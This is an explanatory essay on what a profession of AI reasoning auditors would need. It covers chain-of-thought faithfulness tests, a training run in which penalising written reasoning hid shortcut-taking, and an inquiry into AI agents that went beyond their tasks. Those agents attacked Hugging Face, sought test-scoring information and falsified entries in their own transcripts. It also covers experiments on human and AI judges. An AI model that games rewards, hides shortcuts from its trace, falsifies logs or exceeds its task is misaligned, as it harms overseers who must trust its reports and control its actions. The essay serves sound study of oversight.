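# What skills and institutions a profession of AI reasoning auditors would need

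## What an audit of AI reasoning is, and where one would be needed

An AI reasoning audit is an independent examination of whether an AI system's argument supports its conclusion well enough for the decision that depends on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write arguments many pages long, and people in banking, insurance, medicine, law and science use them to make decisions. Someone has to check these arguments. Accountants, actuaries and expert reviewers check particular kinds of argument, but no established profession checks those written by AI.

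An insurer has to show that its reserves, the money it has set aside to pay customers' claims, are adequate. Suppose an insurer holds $500 million against motor claims and asks an AI system whether that is enough. The system reads ten years of claims records, runs some calculations and returns a forty-step argument. The argument uses the pace of past settlements and the yearly rise in repair costs to estimate that outstanding claims will cost about $480 million, and concludes that the reserves are adequate. While working towards that answer, the system also wrote text for itself, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The transcript is the full record of the run: the trace, the files the system opened, the calculations it ran and their results. An auditor might receive only the forty steps, the steps and the trace, or the whole transcript, and can find out different things from each.

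### Three questions about one argument

An auditor could ask whether the argument is sound, meaning that each step follows and the premises are true. Suppose step 17 assumes that the insurer settles claims as quickly as it always has, but its claims department has fallen behind. Payments to date are then low because of the backlog, so the projected cost comes out too low, and the error carries through every later step. Nothing inside the argument looks wrong, so to catch the error the auditor has to know something about reserving and check step 17 against the insurer's actual operations.

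A different question is how faithful the reasoning trace is, meaning how far it reflects what actually produced the answer. For example, the trace would be unfaithful if the request mentioned that last year's reserves were adequate, this remark tipped the model towards the same answer, and the model then wrote steps to justify it.

An auditor needs to know whether a target steered the argument, because many steps in a reserve argument are choices between defensible assumptions. In a geometry proof it wouldn't matter that the author guessed the theorem first, since true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion. Suppose that ten of the forty steps in the reserve argument are such choices, and that the lower option takes 1% off the estimate each time. A model that picks the lower option every time ends up almost 10% down. The higher options would have given about $531 million instead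 of $480 million, and the reserves would have been short. An auditor would not reject any single step, because the fault lies in the pattern of choices, but an auditor who knows that a target steered them will trust the total much less.

The remaining question is fitness, or whether the argument is good enough for this decision. The figure of $480 million may be a sound estimate of the average outcome, but the decision requires that the money also last through a bad year. The same forty steps might be good enough for an internal forecast but not for a filing with a regulator. An unsound argument can also be good enough. An arithmetic slip of $200,000 makes the argument strictly unsound but doesn't affect whether $500 million is enough.

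These verdicts can differ in practice as well as in invented examples. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. That method is sound and the answer is right, but the description leaves out part of what happened. A right answer can also come with written steps that are neither sound nor faithful. For example, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without noting the change, and finish with the right perimeter. Following the written steps literally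 would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have corrected the error outside them.

An auditor also has to judge whether a model's reasoning is faithful separately from whether its answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared two measures of unfaithfulness with whether models' answers were correct, and found no consistently clear association across data sets and models.

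### Why a reasoning trace is not a record of the process

A model generates a reasoning trace the way it generates any other text, even though the trace looks like a log. Barez and colleagues argue that the underlying computation runs along many paths at once, so a single line of prose can follow at most one of them. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. They ask that changing a step in the trace would change the answer, that the conclusion depend on the stated steps and not on something unstated, and that no important cause be missing. The trace need not report every internal operation. They add soundness as a looser requirement, since a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately.

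Researchers test for faithfulness mostly by planting a hint in the prompt. For example, they might ask a model for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and include the false statement that these add up to 32. If the answer changes from 30 to 32 and the written reasoning, or trace, never mentions the hint, then the hint affected the answer in a way the trace doesn't show. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace.

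Barez and colleagues report a 2025 experiment of this kind in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in its reasoning trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A separate study put DeepSeek-R1 at 59%. The gap suggests that the figure depends a good deal on the test's design, and other researchers have warned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, all of these rates are far below what an auditor would want from a record. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models reasoned their way to "yes" both on whether X is greater than Y and on whether Y is greater than X.

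Another kind of test deletes a step from a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the model didn't use the deleted steps. The model may have a second route to the same answer, or it may react oddly because a trace with a missing step is text it would not have written. The variation between tasks is more informative, because it means that an auditor who has established that a model's traces are faithful in mathematics has learned little about whether they are faithful in medicine.

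The insurer's auditor also can't assume that the forty steps in the report match the trace behind them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 models with publicly available weights. The working text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%.

Training can make all this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features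 of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that penalty on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over. The mechanism probably does, which means that penalising what a model writes about its conduct can make the writing look better while the conduct gets worse.

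Even at the end of that run, though, the traces mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so they are worth an auditor's time to read. A trace that mentions a shortcut is a strong lead, but a trace that mentions none is weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

A model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could raise the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as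 they grow more intelligent. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that outside researchers had voiced a similar worry about that model. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

### One argument, one system or one developer

So far the object of the audit has been a single argument. Suppose the insurer's system writes three thousand a year. An auditor of the system would sample them, run the system on old cases where the true cost of the claims is now known, and plant hints to see which ones change its conclusions. These tests would show how often the system is right under given conditions. The auditor couldn't tell from a 98% rate whether this quarter's argument is among the other 2%, or infer the rate from one excellent argument. Faithfulness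 also matters more when auditing a system, because the auditor can use the stated reasons to predict what the system will do with the next case only if they are the real ones.

A third possible object of an audit is the company that built the model, including how it tests its products, who can stop a release, and how well it guards its data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check the leading developers' safety and security claims. It also proposes that they examine each company as a whole, because a good test result on one component can mislead when the risk arises from how the parts and the people work together.

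According to Brundage and colleagues, most AI audits do not yet examine developers' controls. Even the most advanced rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. Audits of whole companies are still largely an ambition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists legislative proposals that range from audits of single uses to model certification by outside bodies and government approval before release. The first laws to call for AI auditors, in Illinois, California and New York City, also concern systems and developers.

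This is of limited help to the insurer. Brundage and colleagues explicitly leave aside companies that only use models others have built. An audit of the developer might give the insurer good reason to trust the developer with its data and to believe the published test results, but it would not reveal that step 17 is false.

### Assurance, audit, certification, accreditation and independence

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and the older professions use them strictly.

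Assurance is any independent work that gives others grounds to rely on a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI developers, based on how much the auditor checks directly and how much the auditor takes on trust, and they think the upper two are not yet feasible. An audit is assurance against stated criteria. An actuary who reads the forty steps and finds them persuasive may provide valuable assurance, but the review is an audit only if the actuary said beforehand what an adequate argument must contain. Nobody has yet settled those criteria for AI reasoning, which is a large part of why auditing it is difficult.

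Certification is a body's statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. For example, a body could certify an auditor who has passed an examination or a system that has passed a test. Accreditation is an authority's statement that the certifying or testing body is itself competent and impartial. The distinction matters because a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Brundage and colleagues want tiered certifications for auditors within an accreditation programme, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

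Independence means that the auditor has no stake in the verdict and doesn't depend on anyone who has. An outside auditor can easily lack independence. If the insurer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire another next year, the auditor has a reason to find the reserves adequate. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also recommend an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

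### Where someone must already answer for the reasons

The case for such audits is strongest where the law already requires a person or firm to answer for the reasons behind a decision. An actuary signs an opinion on a US insurer's reserves. The maker of a high-risk medical device has to submit evidence that the device is safe to a regulator or an approved body. Banks have long had to test the models they use in lending, although US supervisors' current guidance on model testing excludes generative AI.

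Credit law comes close to requiring faithfulness. Under Regulation B, the US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that copied its reasons from a model's trace would be assuming that the trace was faithful. Given the measurements above, that assumption is unreliable without further testing.

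The rule on expert witnesses in US federal courts instead concerns soundness and fitness. Since December 2023, the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has expressly required the party offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who adopted the forty-step argument would have to defend step 17 in person.

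Researchers in these fields often assume that the trace shows how the model really reasons. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, and found that 21.7% based their methods or safety claims on this assumption. In medicine the share was 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers to compare fields. The survey covered research papers, not working products, so it doesn't show how many hospitals or lenders make the same assumption.

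## The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into 1,300 agent transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts to work out what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organisation, joined METR's team as a contractor. They published their findings on August 26 in the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

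This inquiry is the closest thing so far to a real audit of AI reasoning. Outside investigators examined raw reasoning traces in bulk, tested whether they had all the relevant ones, and published their methods and their doubts. It wasn't strictly an audit, because they had agreed questions but no criteria for the agents' reasoning to meet. They also wanted to know why the agents had acted as they did, whereas the insurer's auditor wants to know whether forty steps support a conclusion. But anyone who audits a long AI argument from its transcript will face the same practical problems, starting with how to get the records.

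### The terms

On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed that the investigators would spend two days at OpenAI's offices and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how much they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

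The investigators' visit grew from two days to six because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut the model down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR took no fee. OpenAI did supply free credits for running its models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

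OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and labeled them as paraphrases. They left out one passage because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. This is a loss in an audit of reasoning, because the exact words are often the evidence and readers can't check a paraphrase without them.

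OpenAI also redacted some details of the method. For example, the investigators calculated that restarts of the agents' computing environments had erased about 7.5% of the agents' running time from the records. They decided this estimate was too high and settled on 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The exact figure matters little. According to Wijk and colleagues, the report notes every other redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

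### Checking the records for gaps

The investigators relied mainly on the transcripts and on a shared message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody knew what share of the relevant activity those transcripts covered.

During the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much of the agents' activity the transcripts contained. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched in more detail and matched six. It then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the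 agents' activity.

OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back to study a fuller set, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and had an AI agent search exhaustively for the source of each one. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found nothing. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 95%. Because many transcripts had missing stretches, they estimate that they captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

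Checking the transcripts and the message board against each other was probably the best piece of auditing in the inquiry. If OpenAI had held back a large batch of transcripts, the investigators would have found messages on the board from agents whose transcripts were missing. The check has limits, because both records came from OpenAI, and it would have missed a withheld transcript if the agent never posted on the board. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, though they think this was a small minority of the traffic.

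The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings considerably. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the inquiry, Cotra said that before the third visit the investigators had seen agents giving each other orders and vetoes but couldn't tell whether these had any effect or were play-acting. They could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out only once they had nearly all the transcripts. An investigator who had accepted the first 285 transcripts might have written a confident report that covered less than a third of the activity.

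### How long the reading would take

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged 2 million tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them, or 65 working years of 2,000 hours each. Semafor compared the transcripts to roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 90,000 words each, those would take about 30 working years to read, so the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

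Reading one transcript of average length would take 100 hours. If the three investigators had only read, for ten hours a day on all six days, together they would have finished just under two.

The $400,000 in credits is about $300 per transcript, and it paid for many passes through the transcripts as well as other experiments. A single human reading of them all would have cost $6.5 million at $50 an hour. The difference in speed is even larger. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators run its model at up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through all the transcripts would in principle take less than seven minutes.

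So the investigators delegated the reading, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, sometimes checked the transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and looked up selected passages themselves. They also read some passages chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out.

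Delegating analysis to AI agents moved the bottleneck from reading the transcripts to reading the agents' reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading them would take one person more than 33 hours, and checking them against the transcripts would take far longer. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

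It has another drawback. As Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph*, people who read documents themselves also come away with new questions. A sweep covers only the question someone thought to ask. The investigators' first sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found examples in follow-up work and only then, on the third visit, ran a sweep for it.

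That sweep found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents had falsified the record of their actions but not their reasoning traces. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a reader could see an agent write that it was about to fake an entry, then see a result that didn't match the command. An auditor would normally trust the action log more than the trace, because traces are often unfaithful, but in these cases the trace revealed that the log was false. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and they looked for subtler ones without finding any. But a good falsification is hard to detect, so they could not rule out having missed some.

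### Errors in the machine reading

The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. They also think an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI.

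Spot checks catch false positives much better than omissions. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, and the investigators judged between three and six of them to be real. A checker can identify the false ones by reading all ten, but has nothing to look up when the sweep misses a case. The sweep for falsified entries missed several that the investigators already knew about from other work, so they could tell that omissions happened but not how often. To estimate the rate, they would have needed something like a planted-error test, in which someone puts known faults into the material and counts how many the reviewer finds.

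The investigators could measure their accuracy where a right answer existed, as it did for the timing of agents' actions. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. Over about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes. The trials somewhat overstated the method's accuracy because most of the known times were close together, which made estimating easier. Where known times are sparse, some estimates may be off by hours.

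There was no answer key for questions about reasoning, such as why agents joined the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had earlier reported that the agents wanted the answers to their test, and corrected this after the inquiry found that most were looking for information about how the test was scored. The finding came from AI agents that tagged the reasons in 100 transcripts from the hour when most agents joined. They found an interest in the scoring system in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When the analysing agent had to pick one main motive for each transcript, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

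The corrected account is probably right, because many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the quoted traces fit that account. The 60% figure is much less certain, because the investigators found the two motives often hard to tell apart and had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring, were around 50%. An auditor reporting such a rate has to define which behavior qualifies before counting cases.

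### Using the auditee's own model

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was also one of the models under investigation and ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers themselves warned that relying on OpenAI's credits and model could weaken the investigation. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) noted that the same company supplied the tool, the subject and the funding.

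The investigators saw signs of bias in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious submission to Hugging Face as routine work, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI agent that reviewed the case for the investigators suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. A second reading by the same model is therefore a poor second opinion, since both readings may share the same bias. The investigators had no specific evidence that either AI agent understated the deception on purpose.

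Deliberate deceit by the analysing model would be a harder problem. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They also worried that reading about agents that cooperated against their instructions could make the analysing model more inclined to do the same. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the method was "completely not robust" to a model that withheld the worst findings. This weakens the reassuring results most, such as the finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, because they depend on the model having reported what it read. The traced messages and falsified entries are less affected because a person can look them up in the record.

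As a precaution, investigators could have another developer's model read some of the traces, then compare the results. This could mean sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor, unless they ran a publicly downloadable model on OpenAI's premises. A different model would also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones, and it would have less obvious reason to protect these agents.

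People could also read a random sample without any AI help. A thousand passages of a thousand words each would take about 67 hours to read, or three days for a team of three. If none of them contained serious misconduct that the model had failed to report, such omissions would probably affect less than about 0.3% of passages. Readers could still miss rare omissions and misconduct that makes sense only in context. The investigators found that short extracts were often unintelligible without much of the surrounding text, so the sample would take longer to read and provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

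### The dispute over access and scope

METR had published its own standard for such investigations in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. In six days, its investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data.

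The missing model matters most for an audit of reasoning, because hint tests and tests that delete reasoning steps both require running the model again. Without it, the investigators could report what the agents wrote about their motives but couldn't test whether those statements were faithful.

Critics also objected to the scope. OpenAI chose the dates, and the period ended just before agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems, which some readers thought was the more alarming event. Others argued that an inquiry is not independent when its subject can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted by TNW, said the whole field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

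Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with bringing them in while its own investigation was under way, answering their questions openly, and supplying more data when they showed that the first sets were inadequate. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

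The report's contents support the inquiry's defenders on the seven questions. OpenAI commented on or redacted drafts four times, and the published version still includes the findings that about 700 agents joined the attack, that some falsified their records, and that none tried to alert a human. A company determined to protect its reputation would have fought to remove those findings. The critics are more convincing on scope, because the power to decide what investigators may ask matters more than the right to redact. The investigators had no mandate to examine the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, so the report can't reassure anyone about it.

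Even without a fee, they depended on OpenAI, because METR needs companies' goodwill to see the next set of transcripts. Rules on auditors' pay would not fix this. Platformer noted that OpenAI had no obligation to disclose this much or to let outsiders in. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have actually observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In this case, getting those facts depended on OpenAI's consent.

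## Experiments on how well people judge machine arguments

The outside investigators of OpenAI's agents delegated most of the reading to a model, but they still had to decide whether to believe its reports. Experimenters have measured how well people make this kind of decision. They typically take questions with known answers, show people an AI's argument for one or both of the possible answers, and count how often people choose the right one. The scores are mostly modest, but most of the judges were lay people with a few minutes and a few hundred words to read, so some of these experiments are much more informative about professional auditors than others.

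### Choosing between two short arguments

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still pick the honest side. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the system.

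Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people they recruited online. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about them and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate was at most 600 words long.

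Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but made people more confident.

Guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. The improvement is probably real, but with so few people the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the final score is compatible with guessing. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, which tended to make them choose the false statement. If debate had only weakened those beliefs and left people guessing, the score would still have risen to 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have improved in this way. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which is also within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore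 fairly good evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, and weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy.

Panels did better than individuals. After people had answered individually, Carro and colleagues grouped their answers into panels, apparently 72 of about three people each, and weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence. Panel accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. When small groups discussed the claims for up to ten minutes, their accuracy hardly changed from the 63% they had reached by reading the debate. This suggests that several auditors reviewing the same argument should record their verdicts separately, and that a meeting may add little.

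Weighting judgments by confidence can help because the more confident judges were right more often. But judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time, and they made up only 28% of the sample.

These experiments differ from auditing the insurer's forty steps. The auditor won't have two statements, one of which is certainly true, or a second AI system arguing that the reserves are too low. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them.

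### Checking an AI system that is usually right

In consultancy experiments, the AI system argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time. An auditor, by contrast, usually knows that the system is right more often than not, and also knows what it concluded.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which they told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time, so checking them was worth the effort only if it raised a participant's score above the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

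In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed an answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again, typically spending about seven minutes in total on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's original answers.

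Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%), but they also rejected roughly 100 answers that were right, so they finished with fewer right answers than if they had accepted everything the chatbot said.

In 20 of the 72 catches, the chatbot gave the right answer when the participant asked, so those catches did not depend on good questioning. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

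Half of the participants first read short AI-written arguments for both answers. They moved less readily towards the chatbot's view and did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, but the planned statistical test showed no reliable benefit.

The second experiment gave participants far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Each person spent about 16 hours checking and earned at least $840. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which the AI had written to help them test its answer.

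The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help a non-expert, so the list may have wasted some of people's time and attention. In the first wave of the experiment, the people with the list did significantly worse. The gap disappeared in a second, smaller wave, in which people could earn $15 for each right answer and had more time, though few used it.

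Participants stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it and again after their research. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those were wrong, and the $15 bonus didn't prevent it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who already expected the AI to be right took every confirmed detail as support for its conclusion. This is worrying for anyone who audits a long argument, because it contains many true details. The insurer's auditor could confirm the repair costs, the number of claims and the arithmetic, and become more confident in a total that depends on the false assumption at step 17.

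Ten more people did the same research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. The group is too small to support much, but it suggests that auditors might do better to reach their own answer before reading the AI's. Suppose an auditor working alone is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On questions with two possible answers, they would agree about 61% of the time, and when they agreed they would be right 89% of the time. The real accuracy would be lower, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. An auditor who reads the AI's answer first loses much of this benefit, because the two opinions are no longer independent.

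In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who consulted a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that much of the gain came from people who answered what they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. An insurer's auditor often will, for example about the backlog in the claims department.

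### AI systems as judges

AI judges cost far less than human ones, but debate helps them less reliably. Carro and colleagues also used several weaker models as judges. When given no instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Most of the other commercial models showed no significant change, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

They also had panels of AI judges discuss the case. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that was right but outvoted gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was wrong and outvoted switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, the pattern reversed, and discussion among seven such judges improved accuracy. The human groups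 showed no such loss, but the result for AI panels is another reason to distrust a second opinion from the same model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a looser form of debate on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, the weaker judge did better with debate than when it heard only the proposer, endorsing wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

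A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange of rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues did not test human judges, but if the result also holds for them, an auditor could get most of the benefit of debate by asking one capable model for objections and checking each one.

### Professionals reviewing AI output

Lay judges may be a poor guide to what trained people would do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after their training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, rated whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

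The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But judging by the published counts, the AI's answers were right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying them. The same was true of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment.

The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the doctor had been right before seeing its answer, and in 31 of the 48 the doctor kept the right answer. In the other 44 of the 92, the doctor was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's answer. So when the AI was wrong, the doctors' final answers were right in about a third of cases, down from about half before they saw its advice.

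Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so cause and effect may partly run the other way, because doctors who found the wrong answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Either way, looking at the sources did not protect the doctors who thought they saw support there. An auditor of a long argument would probably also start with its sources, and needs to remember that a source can support a sentence without supporting the conclusion.

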